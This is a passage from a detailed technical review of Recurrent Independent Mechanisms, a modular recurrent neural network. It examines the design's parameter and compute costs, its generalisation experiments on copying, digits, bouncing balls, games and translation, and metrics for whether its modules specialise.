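Goyal and colleagues say the attention mechanisms add a rather small number of weights. They list communication keys and values of size 32, with four heads. The queries, keys and values of six modules take 6 × 3 × 100 × 32 = 57,600 weights if 32 is the total over the heads, or 230,400 if it is the size for each head. The larger figure nearly equals the number of recurrent weights in the modules.

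Reading the input takes more weights. In the same settings, the value that a module reads from the input is four times as long as its state, or 400 numbers for a module of 100 units. An LSTM module needs 4 × 100 × 400 = 160,000 weights to process this value, so six modules need 960,000. The recurrent and communication weights bring the total to between 1.26 and 1.43 million, not far below the recurrent weights of the monolithic LSTM. The LSTM also needs input weights, but only 2,400 for each number in its input. So a RIM network with these settings has far fewer recurrent weights than an LSTM with the same number of units, but it isn't necessarily a much smaller model.

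### Computation that the mask does not save

Dividing the network into six modules reduces the recurrent arithmetic, because each step uses 240,000 recurrent weights instead of 1,440,000, even when all six modules are updated. Running only the four active modules would reduce this to 160,000, but the published implementation updates all six and discards two of the results.

Goyal and colleagues don't explain why they compute updates for inactive modules, but the likely reason is that they train on 64 sequences at once, and each sequence can have a different set of active modules at any step. Graphics processors can quickly update every module for every sequence with a single batched matrix multiplication. To skip the inactive modules, the program would have to collect a different subset for each sequence and then put the results back in the right places. With four of six modules active, it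 computes 384 module updates per step and discards 128.

Even a program that skipped inactive modules would have to score every module against each new input to rank them. It could slightly reduce the computation needed for communication by reusing the inactive modules' keys and values, which change only when their states change. Goyal and colleagues list faster computation among the possible benefits of modularity, but in their implementation any speedup could come only from the smaller recurrent matrices.

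### Choices left to the designer

Goyal and colleagues count two settings that an LSTM lacks, k_T and k_A. The designer must also choose the module size, the number of heads and the size of the keys and values for each kind of attention, whether the modules are LSTMs or GRUs, and whether to restrict communication to the top-scoring sources.

With a fixed total number of units, adding modules makes each one smaller. With 600 units, three modules have 480,000 recurrent weights in total and twelve have 120,000. Goyal and colleagues want modules simple enough that none can model the whole problem alone, but they give no rule for the right size. They found that too few active modules tend to make training harder, while too many weaken the gains in generalisation. They leave letting the network vary the number of active modules to future work.

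The designer can't easily add modules after training, because a new module would have untrained weights. Entity networks and the Relational Memory Core avoid this problem by using the same weights for every slot.

### The shared decoder

To produce an output, such as the next video frame or an agent's next action, Goyal and colleagues join the states of all modules, active or not, into one long vector and pass it to a single decoder. They acknowledge that this decoder can fail in new environments even if the modules generalise to them.

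The separation between the modules does not extend to the output, because the decoder can combine any part of the vector with any other. It may therefore depend on combinations of states that were common in training. Suppose one module tracks a ball that was always on the left in training, and another tracks a ball that was always on the right. If both balls now appear on the left, each module may track its ball correctly, but the decoder has never received these two states together.

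Goyal and colleagues found that an extra attention layer on the output seemed to improve results, but they left it out of the published model. Lin tried component-wise decoders, which turn each module's state into a separate image and opacity mask, then blend the images according to the masks. Lin tested them against the joined decoder in networks with six modules that received their input through slot attention. On videos of moving coloured shapes, the mean squared error was 80.65 with the joined decoder and 39.60 with the better of two component-wise decoders. On videos of moving digits, the errors were 88.99 and 73.88.

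The choice of decoder made a large difference to accuracy, at least on the coloured shapes. But Lin trained and tested on the same kinds of video and kept all six modules active at every step. The experiment therefore does not show whether a component-wise decoder would remain accurate under changed conditions in which a joined one fails.

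## Generalisation under changed conditions: the original experiments

Goyal and colleagues tested their claim about generalisation by training RIM networks under one set of conditions and evaluating them under another. Between 2019 and 2021 they did this with sequences of digits, images read pixel by pixel, videos of bouncing balls, simulated agents and translated text. They wrote that they wanted to show the design's versatility rather than beat highly optimised baselines. In most tests the main baseline was an LSTM.

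A model that scores higher in new conditions may have learned the task better, so its score under the training conditions matters too. RIM networks with every module active are also a useful comparison, because their modules are separate and communicate but don't compete for activation. If such a network beats the LSTM, competition can't be the reason for that advantage.

### Copying over a longer gap

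In the copying task, the network reads ten random digits from 0 to 8, then a run of zeros, then a 9, which signals it to reproduce the ten digits in order. Goyal and colleagues trained with 50 zeros and tested with 200.

| Model | Error with 50 zeros | Error with 200 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| RIM network, six modules, 2, 3 or 4 active | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RIM network, five modules, 2 active | 0.00 | 0.00 |
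| Relational Memory Core | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Transformer | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Neural Turing Machine (a network with an external memory) | 0.00 | 2.54 |
| LSTM, 600 units | 0.00 | 3.56 |
| LSTM, 300 units | 0.00 | 4.32 |

The error is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct digit. Guessing evenly among nine digits gives an error of ln 9, or about 2.2, per digit. Goyal and colleagues describe the reported figure only as the error for the last ten steps, which could mean an average per digit or a sum over the ten digits. With 200 zeros, an average would mean that both LSTMs did worse than guessing, while a sum would mean that the larger LSTM still gave the correct digit a probability of about 70% on average. A sum seems more likely, because some networks in the ablations (versions of the network with parts removed) had training errors as high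 as 3.3, and any network can learn to guess evenly.

The ranking is the same whether the reported error is an average over digits or a sum, but the size of the failures differs. The Relational Memory Core's error of 0.13 corresponds to a probability of about 88% for each correct digit if it is an average and 99% if it is a sum. Goyal and colleagues list this model among the baselines that "substantially degrade", which is hard to justify if the error is a sum.

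The RIM result makes sense given the update rule, because an inactive module keeps its state whether the input contains 50 zeros or 200. But k_A modules update even on blank input, so the digits are preserved only if the modules that hold them are not among those selected.

An LSTM's forget gates limit how precisely it can store the digits. With a forget gate of 0.99, a memory cell keeps about 61% of its content over 50 steps and 13% over 200. With a forget gate of 0.9999, it keeps 99.5% and 98%. Training on 50 zeros does little to push the gates from 0.99 towards 0.9999.

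Simpler changes than dividing the network into modules can also help LSTMs remember over long gaps. In *Slower is Better* (2021), LSTMs trained on a gap of 200 steps did better on longer gaps if they started with chrono initialisation, which sets the forget gates to hold information for a long time. Ordinary LSTMs did better on gaps shorter than 200 steps. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an LSTM with standard gates made no progress on a copying task because its forget gates never came close enough to 1. Several changes to the gates or their starting values solved the task completely. Goyal and colleagues did not compare RIMs with an LSTM modified in this way, so part of the difference in their table may come from a poorly initialised baseline.

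### Copying with parts of the network removed

In the copying-task ablations, none of nine RIM networks without communication attention learned the task fully, even with 50 zeros. Their training errors ranged from 0.2 to 3.3, and their test errors from 0.56 to 5.0. The networks with all but one module active had the lowest training errors. Communication probably matters because a module holding some of the digits has to release them at the right time, and without communication it can't get that timing from the other modules.

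The networks without input attention had every module active and communicating. They all learned the training task, with these errors at 200 zeros:

| Modules, all active | Total units | Error with 200 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 512 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 256 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 600 | 0.7 |

A single module, which has no others to compete with, had an error of 0.2, compared with 3.56 for the 600-unit LSTM. Most of the improvement over the LSTM on this task therefore doesn't require several modules or competition among them. The single module differs from an LSTM in its communication step. Because the module can read only from itself, this step adds a learned linear function of its state to that state. Goyal and colleagues do not examine why this helps so much.

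The jump from 0.2 with one module to 1.8 with two modules of the same total size has no obvious explanation. The table gives one number per setting and no measure of spread, so some of these differences may be chance.

Competition seems to remove the remaining error. With input attention, communication and nine modules, the error at 200 zeros was 0.00 with three, four or five modules active. It rose to 0.01, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.24 with six, seven, eight and nine active. With only two active, the network had a training error of 0.24, so it had not fully learned the task.

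Goyal and colleagues conclude that activating 30% to 70% of the modules works best, but their larger networks tolerated higher proportions. With 24 modules, the error was zero with 20 active (83%) and 0.42 with 22 active. With 16 modules, it was zero with 12 active and 0.26 with 14. Both networks worked with four inactive modules and made errors with two. The number of inactive units may therefore matter more than the proportion, since ten digits need a certain amount of space whatever the size of the network. The rule isn't strict, because the six-module network made no errors with only two inactive modules.

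Goyal and colleagues also tried an adding task, where the network reads a stream of numbers and must add those that a second stream marks. They trained on 50 steps and tested on 200, then trained on 500 and tested on 1,000. All 20 RIM settings had an error of 0.0. The results table includes neither an LSTM nor a network with every module active, so it does not show whether the modules or the competition were responsible.

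### Handwritten digits at higher resolution

The sequential MNIST test also lengthens the sequence, but does so by increasing the image resolution. The network reads a black-and-white image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, row by row, and then classifies it. Goyal and colleagues trained on 14×14 images and tested on 16×16, 19×19 and 24×24 images, so the sequence grew from 196 steps to as many as 576. They expected some modules to respond to the digit's pixels and others to the empty background, so that the modules storing the digit could stay inactive through longer empty stretches.

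Besides lengthening the empty stretches, a larger image increases the number of steps between a pixel and the one directly above it, from 14 in a 14×14 image to 24 in a 24×24 image. A network that has learned to recognise a vertical stroke by its 14-step spacing will have trouble with the new spacing, however good its memory is.

Shortly after the first version of the paper appeared, a programmer repeated the test in a third-party PyTorch implementation of RIMs (2020). The table gives the accuracy Goyal and colleagues reported, followed by the accuracy from the reimplementation. All the models have 600 units, and the RIM networks have six modules.

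| Model | 16×16 | 19×19 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIM network, k_A = 4 | 90.0% / 87.9% | 73.4% / 69.8% | 38.1% / 46.2% |
| RIM network, k_A = 5 | 88.3% / 88.7% | 43.1% / 59.3% | 22.1% / 28.9% |
| RIM network, k_A = 6 | 85.5% / 80.3% | 56.2% / 56.2% | 30.9% / 37.5% |
| LSTM | 84.5% / 80.4% | 52.2% / 39.7% | 21.9% / 20.5% |

With four active modules, the RIM network beat the LSTM at 19×19 by 21 percentage points in the original test and by 30 in the repeat. None of the other baselines in the original came close at that size. The transformer was the best model at 16×16, with 91.2%, but dropped to 51.6% at 19×19, where the Relational Memory Core reached 54.2%. Every model did badly at 24×24, where the RIM network had a clear lead with 38.1% and random guessing gives about 10%.

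In the original results at 19×19, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 43.1% as k_A went from six to five, then rose to 73.4% at four. With five active modules, the RIM network did worse than the LSTM at that size. If the benefit came from leaving modules inactive, accuracy should have risen steadily as k_A fell. The reimplementation shows a steady rise at 19×19, but at 24×24 it has the same dip at five. Goyal and colleagues report no results for fewer than four active modules, so the best value may be below four.

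Scores differ between the two sets of results. At 19×19, the gap is 16 points for the same nominal design (k_A = 5) and 12 points for the LSTM. Goyal and colleagues averaged over three trials but did not report the spread. Only the lead of the network with four active modules is clearly larger than this variation.

In the original results, the accuracies with four and five active modules differ by less than two points at 16×16, the size closest to the training images, but by 30 points at 19×19. Accuracy under familiar conditions would not have shown which value of k_A would generalise better to larger images, so k_A is difficult to choose in advance.

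### Bouncing balls

The next experiments change the number of objects. Goyal and colleagues used videos of balls with different masses and sizes that bounce off the walls and each other. During training, the network received each true frame and predicted the next. In testing, it received 15 true frames and then predicted the next 35 by feeding its own predictions back in, so its errors could build up.

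"Recurrent Independent Mechanisms" compares a RIM network with an LSTM, both trained on videos of four balls and tested on six to eight, and then the reverse. The networks trained on four balls were also tested on videos where an invisible "curtain" hides part of the scene. In each case, the RIM network's predictions had a lower error than the LSTM's, and the gap was larger when the number of balls changed. Doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units barely narrowed the gap, which counts against the LSTM being too small as the explanation.

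The paper presents these results as curves and sample videos, without a table of numbers. Goyal and colleagues caution that their error measure becomes unreliable after about ten predicted frames, because collisions make the paths hard to predict. The error over most of the 35-frame period is therefore weak evidence of which model is better. The curtain test separates the two designs less than the other tests do, since the LSTM could also track balls behind the curtain.

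In a related test, the networks trained on 20,000 videos of three moving balls and one fixed ball, then predicted one frame ahead in videos with one to six moving balls. RIMs beat the LSTM and the Relational Memory Core when the number of balls differed from training. Goyal and colleagues kept the best of three training runs for each model, so the results show what each design can achieve but not how often it fails.

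On bouncing balls, a version of the network without input attention and one with a single attention head both made larger errors during the continued prediction than the full network. Mittal and colleagues compared several settings of their layered version of RIMs, also on bouncing balls, and the best one activated only some of the modules in each layer. Alex Lamb is an author of both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check.

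On videos of moving digits, Lin found the opposite. The networks saw ten frames and predicted the next ten, and a lower mean squared error is better. With all six modules active, the RIM network had an error of 96.25 on the digits, against 89.49 for an ordinary GRU. On Lin's other dataset, videos of moving coloured shapes, it did better than the GRU, with 74.78 against 85.58, but Lin reports no results there with fewer modules active. Activating only some of the modules made things much worse on the digits:

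| Active modules in training | Active modules in testing | Error on moving digits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 96.25 |
| 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 131.66 |
| 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 123.36 |
| 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 155.29 |
| 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 134.26 |
| 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 191.26 |

Lin suggests that the modules that rarely won the ranking remained poorly trained and disrupted the others once all six were active. A network with slot attention and a component-wise decoder showed the same pattern. Its error rose from 76.69 with all six modules active to 105.99 with three and 124.50 with two.

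Lin's results do not directly contradict the bouncing-ball results, because Lin tested on the same kinds of video as in training. A constraint can lower accuracy under familiar conditions and still help under new ones. However, Goyal and colleagues describe sparse activation as necessary, and it lowered accuracy on Lin's digits. The objects in Lin's videos never collide, so if independent modules suit any scene, they should suit this one. *Slot State Space Models* (2024) also includes a bouncing-ball test, in which RIMs did better than models with an undivided state but worse than models with slots.

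### Distractors and larger mazes

Several of the remaining tests use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In one, from the BabyAI set of simple grid worlds, the agent must fetch a particular object from among distractors. It sees only the squares just ahead of it and gets a reward only when it succeeds, so it has to remember what it has seen. Goyal and colleagues then added kinds of distractors that the agent had not encountered in training.

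The RIM agent performed perfectly with the familiar distractors and somewhat worse with the new ones, though still far better than the LSTM agent. But the LSTM agent also struggled with the familiar distractors, so it may have scored poorly with the new ones because it never learned the task. The experiment therefore can't separate better learning from better generalisation. Goyal and colleagues attribute the result to top-down attention, which lets modules ignore distracting input, but they did not test this by comparing the RIM agent with a version without competition on this task.

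The third-party implementation includes a similar experiment in which the agents had mostly learned the training task equally well. The programmer trained agents on the easiest level of three MiniGrid tasks and tested them on harder levels. The return lies between 0 and 1 and is higher if the agent finishes sooner. The RIM networks have four modules. Each table cell lists the return on the training level, then on the harder levels.

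| Task and levels | RIM, k_A = 3 | RIM, k_A = 2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, 5×5, then 16×16 | 0.91, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.84 |
| Two connected rooms, then four, then six | 0.81, 0.66, 0.05 | 0.81, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.82, 0.04, 0.00 |
| Door and key, 5×5, then 6×6, 8×8, 16×16 | 0.90, 0.68, 0.38, 0.18 | 0.85, 0.62, 0.29, 0.13 | 0.90, 0.63, 0.35, 0.12 |

On the connected rooms, all three agents started with similar returns. With four rooms, the RIM agent with three active modules kept most of its return, while the LSTM lost nearly all of its return. With six rooms, every agent failed. On the door-and-key task, the best RIM agent led the LSTM by 0.03 to 0.06, and the other RIM agent trailed the LSTM on two of the three harder levels. On the empty room, the RIM agents already led in training, and their lead didn't grow. So the modules gave a large advantage on only one of the three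 tasks, and that advantage depended on the number of active modules, k_A.

The same dependence makes some later comparisons hard to interpret. *RigLSTM* (2023), which proposes another modular recurrent network, also trained agents on the easiest MiniGrid levels and tested them on harder ones, with three random seeds each. Its agents beat the RIM agents in most environments. The researchers had to implement RIMs themselves because no source code was available for the task, and they used four modules with two active. In the third-party tests, that setting was the weaker one on both the connected rooms and the door-and-key task.

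### A simulated runner with noisy joints

An imitation learning test gives the cleanest comparison between sparse and full activation. The networks learned to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from an expert's recorded behaviour. They saw images rather than joint measurements, so they had to work out the runner's speed from several frames. In testing, Goyal and colleagues added noise to the joints, which put the runner in positions absent from the expert's recordings.

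| Model | Reward without noise | Reward with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5,400 ± 100 | 2,500 ± 300 | 54% |
| RIM network, 3 of 6 active | 5,300 ± 200 | 3,800 ± 200 | 28% |
| RIM network, 6 of 6 active | 5,500 ± 100 | 2,700 ± 400 | 51% |
| RIM network without input attention | 5,400 ± 100 | 3,200 ± 50 | 41% |

All four models did about equally well without noise, so differences in how well they learned the task can't explain the gaps under noise. Dividing the network into modules did little by itself, since the RIM network with all six active lost almost as much performance as the LSTM. Most of the improvement came from limiting the number of active modules to three. This fits the idea that a network handles noise better if it keeps the noise out of part of its state.

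The version without input attention scored 3,200, against 2,700 for the network with input attention and all six modules active, although the latter's scores varied widely. Input attention may therefore help only when it also selects modules. Goyal and colleagues do not state how many runs the figures summarise, and they tested only one kind of disturbance on one simulated body.

### Atari games

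Goyal and colleagues also replaced the LSTM with a RIM network in an agent that learned to play Atari video games. They used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with the default settings of an existing program, and changed only the recurrent network. Their table compares average scores over three trials in 41 games, using a RIM network with six modules, five of them active. The RIM agent scored higher in 35 games, the LSTM agent in five, and they tied on Pong.

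Some of the gains are very large, and one of the losses is too:

| Game | LSTM agent | RIM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 26,320 | 230,324 |
| Up'n Down | 70,000 | 390,000 |
| Asterix | 3,090 | 21,040 |
| Zaxxon | 200 | 15,000 |
| Breakout | 593 | 590 |
| Krull | 10,000 | 7,900 |
| Kangaroo | 13,000 | 1,800 |

These results are weak evidence about generalisation, because the agents trained and played in the same games. Goyal and colleagues argue that the data still change, since an improving agent reaches parts of a game it has not seen, so they expect a network that generalises well to learn faster. The argument is plausible, but faster learning can have other causes, such as gradients that pass more easily through small recurrent matrices. In Zaxxon, the LSTM agent hardly learned to play, so the ratio of the scores mostly reflects the baseline's failure.

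Goyal and colleagues suggest that selective activation helps on Demon Attack because the player must switch quickly between shooting distant aliens and dodging fire from near ones, and the agent can switch its processing to match. They do not test this explanation, and they offer none for the loss on Kangaroo.

In an ablation on 30 games, Goyal and colleagues removed input attention and let all modules communicate at every step. The scores fell substantially but stayed above the LSTM's, so on Atari, too, part of the gain does not depend on competition. The evidence on how many modules should be active is contradictory. They write in the main text that five active modules did slightly better than four, but in an appendix figure caption that five did slightly worse. In both places they add that the results were similar on most games, so the difference is probably too small to measure with three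 trials.

Goyal and colleagues also ran an experiment, which they call very preliminary, that comes closer to a test of transfer. They trained agents on three games, Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, and then checked whether the learned features helped in twelve others. The features helped in nine games with RIMs, in three with the LSTM, and in eight with progressive networks, an earlier method designed for transfer. Earlier training hurt performance in the other three games with RIMs and in two with progressive networks.

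### Translation from written to spoken language

The last test used text instead of games. Goyal and colleagues trained models to translate English into German on news articles and European Parliament records, then tested them on transcribed talks, such as TED talks. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second condition, the models also learned to translate English into French.

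| Training data | Transformer | LSTM | RIM network |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22.89 | 21.32 | 23.71 |
| English to German and English to French | 22.92 | 20.37 | 24.23 |

The LSTM and the RIM network had comparable numbers of parameters. Adding French to the training lowered the LSTM's score by 0.95 and raised the RIM network's by 0.52, as would be expected if separate modules reduce interference between tasks. However, the differences are small, and the table gives no spread across runs. It also has no scores for news or parliamentary text, so the RIM network may translate better in general but lose at least as much as the LSTM when the style of the text changes.

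### The contribution of competition

The tests that include a RIM network with all modules active allow a rough estimate of how much competition contributes. The copying figures in the table come from networks with nine modules, and the other figures come from networks with six.

| Test under changed conditions | LSTM | RIM, all active | RIM, some active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying with 200 zeros (error) | 3.56 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
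| Digits at 19×19 (accuracy) | 52.2% | 56.2% | 73.4% |
| Digits at 24×24 (accuracy) | 21.9% | 30.9% | 38.1% |
| HalfCheetah with noise (reward) | 2,500 | 2,700 | 3,800 |

On HalfCheetah, the sparse RIM network beat the LSTM by 1,300 points, and competition accounts for 1,100 of them (85%). Competition accounts for 81% of the margin over the LSTM on digits at 19×19, 44% on digits at 24×24, and about 7% on copying. In the third-party results for digits, its share is 45% at 19×19 and 34% at 24×24.

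The estimate for the digits favours competition because it uses k_A = 4, the best setting tried. At both sizes, the network did worse with k_A = 5 than with all six modules active. The copying comparison also pairs a 900-unit RIM network with a 600-unit LSTM. Even so, the pattern varies too much between tasks for any single component to explain the results. Copying requires little more than communication and reliable storage, while the runner with noisy joints seems to benefit from modules that stay inactive.

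### Tuning and choice of baselines

Goyal and colleagues write that they did not tune their design systematically and that tuning might improve its results considerably. For Atari, they did not search over settings. Using the same settings for both models avoids giving RIMs special treatment, but one set of defaults may not suit both. The chrono-initialised LSTMs show how much a single starting value can change the result on a memory task. A fairer comparison would tune each model separately by the same procedure. *Feature-Attending Recurrent Modules for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tuned every architecture on the BabyAI task of placing one object next to another before testing its own design against an LSTM and RIMs.

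The baselines also vary in strength between tests. The copying and digit classification tests include transformers and several memory networks, but on BabyAI, HalfCheetah and the main Atari comparison, the only baseline architecture is an LSTM. Beating an LSTM shows that RIMs have an advantage over a single undivided state, but not over other ways of dividing the state. The entity network and the Relational Memory Core would have been natural baselines to add, since Goyal and colleagues had already run both on the digit test.

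Recent papers have also drawn on RIMs for design ideas. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) builds on the layered version by Mittal and colleagues, and *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) cites RIMs as an example of modules that update according to context and feedback. These citations add no measurements to the results from 2019 to 2021.

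## Specialisation: whether modules take on separate jobs

Goyal and colleagues claim that competition makes the modules specialise and that specialisation improves generalisation. Generalisation scores alone cannot confirm this. A RIM network could also beat an LSTM because its small recurrent matrices are easier to train, or because its inactive modules store information exactly. Checking the claim requires finding out which modules run, when they run and what each contributes.

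### Sparse activation, activation patterns and specialisation

Sparse activation means that only some modules update at each step. RIM networks do this by design, because the ranking always picks k_A modules. A network with random weights is as sparse as a trained one, so sparse activation doesn't show what the modules have learned.

A network has distinct activation patterns if different kinds of input regularly activate different modules. This can happen without any learning. In the earlier example with four modules, the queries were arbitrary numbers, but inputs A and B still activated different pairs of modules because their keys differed.

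Specialisation is a stable match between particular modules and particular processes or rules in the data. It depends on what the modules compute as well as when they run. If a network used modules 1 and 4 at odd time steps and modules 2 and 3 at even ones, but all four had learned the same function, the modules would not have separate jobs despite the regular activation pattern. A network can also specialise without sparse activation. For example, four modules could each track a different ball and all run at every step.

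Modules can have distinct activation patterns without learning to do separate jobs, as an experiment on image classifiers shows. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divided a layer of a classifier into modules and added a training term that pushed each image to strongly favour one module. In one version, all modules stayed active during training. The module-selection scores still came to match the classes of the images, but the network worked poorly when only the top-scoring module ran at test time. Each image could use every module during training, so no module had to do a job alone.

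Separate weights don't guarantee specialisation either. Rossigneux and Haroun cite a 2025 study by Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman, who found that dividing a network's structure into modules is not enough to make the modules do different jobs.

### The evidence from RIM networks

For the copying task, Goyal and colleagues plotted which modules were active at each step. The pattern looks different during the blank stretch than when the network reads or reproduces the digits, and they take this as a sign of specialisation. This is suggestive, but an untrained network might show something similar, because blank input has a different key from the digits. They report no comparison with an untrained network and no count of how consistently the same modules run during the blanks.

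The pattern fits what the task requires. Since the network recalls the digits perfectly after 200 blanks, it must have separated storage from the processing of blank input, which is a very simple division of labour. Goyal and colleagues reported only accuracies for the test with handwritten digits, so it is unclear whether the modules divided digit and background as expected.

Goyal and colleagues examined individual modules on the bouncing-balls task. Each of the six modules had its own encoder and saw only one of six horizontal strips of the image. There were four balls, and four modules could be active at once. Early in training, the active modules corresponded closely to the positions of the balls, but this correlation later weakened. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the balls move so predictably that a better-trained model does not need to attend to them constantly.

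This experiment can't show that modules learn to divide the balls among themselves, because the researchers assigned each module its strip of the image. A ball that moves down the image passes from one module's strip to the next, so the modules correspond to regions, not objects. Agreement by chance is also high, because with four of six modules active, the module for a strip that contains a ball would run two thirds of the time even if the selection ignored the balls. Goyal and colleagues give sample images and a description but don't report a number for the correlation.

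Their explanation for the later weakening also makes it less likely that each ball has its own module. If the module that detects a ball is inactive, its record of the ball goes out of date, so an active module has to track the ball instead. If the trained network predicts well without activating the modules that detect the balls, several modules probably share the information about each ball.

A further experiment removed modules one at a time. Goyal and colleagues trained RIM networks on videos of one or two handwritten digits that move and bounce off the walls. They gave each network five true frames and had it predict the next 25 with one module masked out. They concluded that the modules co-adapt, meaning that they come to rely on one another, unless few of them are active:

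| Modules | Active modules | Average share of steps at which a module is active | Co-adaptation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40% | No |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | No |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | Yes |

They also tried masking parts of LSTMs, transformers, Relational Memory Cores and recurrent entity networks, and all of these failed completely.

The results are rows of predicted frames, without error figures, and they may have a simpler explanation than co-adaptation. The ratio k_A/k_T, in the third column, rises with the reported co-adaptation. Masking one module removes more of the computation when each module is active more often, so the denser networks might have done worse even if their modules relied on one another no more than those in the sparser networks.

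The test also measures independence more than specialisation. Goyal and colleagues wanted masking to have little effect on the whole model. But if removing a module changes nothing, the module may be idle or duplicate another one. Removing a specialised module should cause a specific failure, such as one digit disappearing while the other keeps moving correctly. Goyal and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

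### Data with known rules

In videos, it is hard to say which jobs the modules should have taken on, because nobody has a list of the processes in the data. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by generating data from rules they chose. Bengio is also an author of the RIM paper, and Mittal led the work on its layered version.

Each example has an input x and a label c that indicates which rule produces the output. If x is (1, 2) and c stands for addition, the correct output is 3. If c stands for multiplication, it is 2. A perfectly specialised network would use a different module for each value of c. Mittal and colleagues wrote the rules in three forms, to suit three kinds of network:

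- For feedforward networks, the output is α_c x₁ + β_c x₂, and each rule has its own α and β.
- For attention networks, every element of a sequence has its own rule, which determines which two other elements to look up and how to combine their contents.
- For recurrent networks, a state follows s_n = A_c s_{n−1} + B_c x_n, and the output is a weighted sum of the entries of s_n. A new rule applies at every step.

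The recurrent form is the closest to the setting for which Goyal and colleagues designed RIMs. For each form, Mittal and colleagues compared four types of model, all of which receive both x and c:

| Model | Output | What determines the weights p_m |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | One network's output | There are no modules |
| Modular | Σ p_m y_m, a weighted sum of the modules' outputs | Each module's confidence, computed from x and c |
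| Modular-op | Σ p_m y_m | A learned function of c alone |
| GT-Modular | The output of the module assigned to rule c | The true rule |

The GT (ground truth) model serves as an oracle because it is perfectly specialised from the start. Each model in the table is a special case of the one above it, so a large enough monolithic network could compute anything the oracle computes. Differences in the results must therefore come from training or limited size.

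Mittal and colleagues tested five numbers of rules, from 2 to 32, always with as many modules as rules. They also varied the model size (five sizes), the task type (regression or classification), the random set of rules (five sets) and the random seed (five seeds). For one kind of network, this makes 4 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 models. The attention networks had two versions of the lookup, bringing the total to about 20,000. Every training step used newly generated data, so the models could not overfit a limited set of examples.

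### Measuring collapse and specialisation

Mittal and colleagues start from an activation matrix A, whose entry A_rm is the probability that module m is active when rule r applies. There are R modules and R equally common rules, so module m's overall share of the activity, p(m), is the average of column m of A. Lower is better for all of their scores.

Collapse-Worst depends on the least-used module:

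C_W = 1 − R · min p(m)

The score is 0 if all modules are used equally, each with a share of 1/R, and 1 if any module is never active.

Alignment is the distance between A and the nearest permutation matrix. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it describes a network with exactly one module for each rule. The distance is a normalised sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two matrices.

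Inverse mutual information is

S = 1 − I(m; r) / log R

where I(m; r) is the mutual information between module and rule, which measures how much knowing the active module reveals about the rule. The most it can be is log R, when each module corresponds to exactly one rule, and then S is 0.

Suppose a network with four rules has this activation matrix:

| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
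|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Module 3 never fires and module 4 covers two rules. The modules' shares are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5, so Collapse-Worst is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1.

For alignment, the nearest permutation matrix assigns rule 3 or rule 4 to module 3. This changes two entries by 1 each, so the distance is 2. Mittal and colleagues don't specify how they normalise the distance, but dividing by 8, the largest possible distance between two such matrices, gives a score of 0.25.

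The rule completely determines the module here, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the modules' shares, which is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits. The maximum for four rules is 2 bits, so the inverse mutual information score is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25.

The same calculations for three other patterns show why one score isn't enough:

| Activation pattern | Collapse-Worst | Alignment | Inverse mutual information |
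|---|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Module 3 idle, module 4 covers two rules | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Module 1 covers all four rules | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All modules share every rule equally | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

A network can avoid collapse entirely without specialising at all, as in the last row. Collapse-Worst also gives the same score to a network with one idle module and a network with three. Mittal and colleagues therefore add an average version that covers all the modules.

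Their last score, adaptation, tests whether the modules' shares follow the rules' shares when some rules become more common than others. Suppose the four rules make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data. In the example with module 3 idle, the modules' shares are 10%, 20%, 0% and 70%. Sorted from smallest to largest, the two lists differ by 10, 10, 10 and 30 percentage points, which add up to a score of 0.6 for this mixture. The full score averages over many random mixtures.

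### Results with 2 to 32 rules

The oracle model performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was large when there were many rules. It also learned faster. With only a few rules, the monolithic models did about as well as the specialised ones, and sometimes better.

The modular models that had to learn their own specialisation usually beat the monolithic ones, but often by only a small margin. They specialised better than a model with random activations but much less well than the oracle. Both collapse and poor specialisation became worse as the number of rules grew, which is when specialisation would have helped most.

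Modular-op, which chooses its modules from the rule label alone, performed better than the ordinary modular models and collapsed less, but it specialised only marginally better. Irrelevant parts of the input therefore explain only part of the ordinary models' trouble. Even when a model chooses modules using exactly the right information, training by gradient descent doesn't reliably give each rule its own module.

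One figure caption in the paper implies that the learned models collapse less than the random ones. This can't be right on average, because random activation uses all modules equally and so has a collapse score of 0. The main text correctly says that the learned models collapse more.

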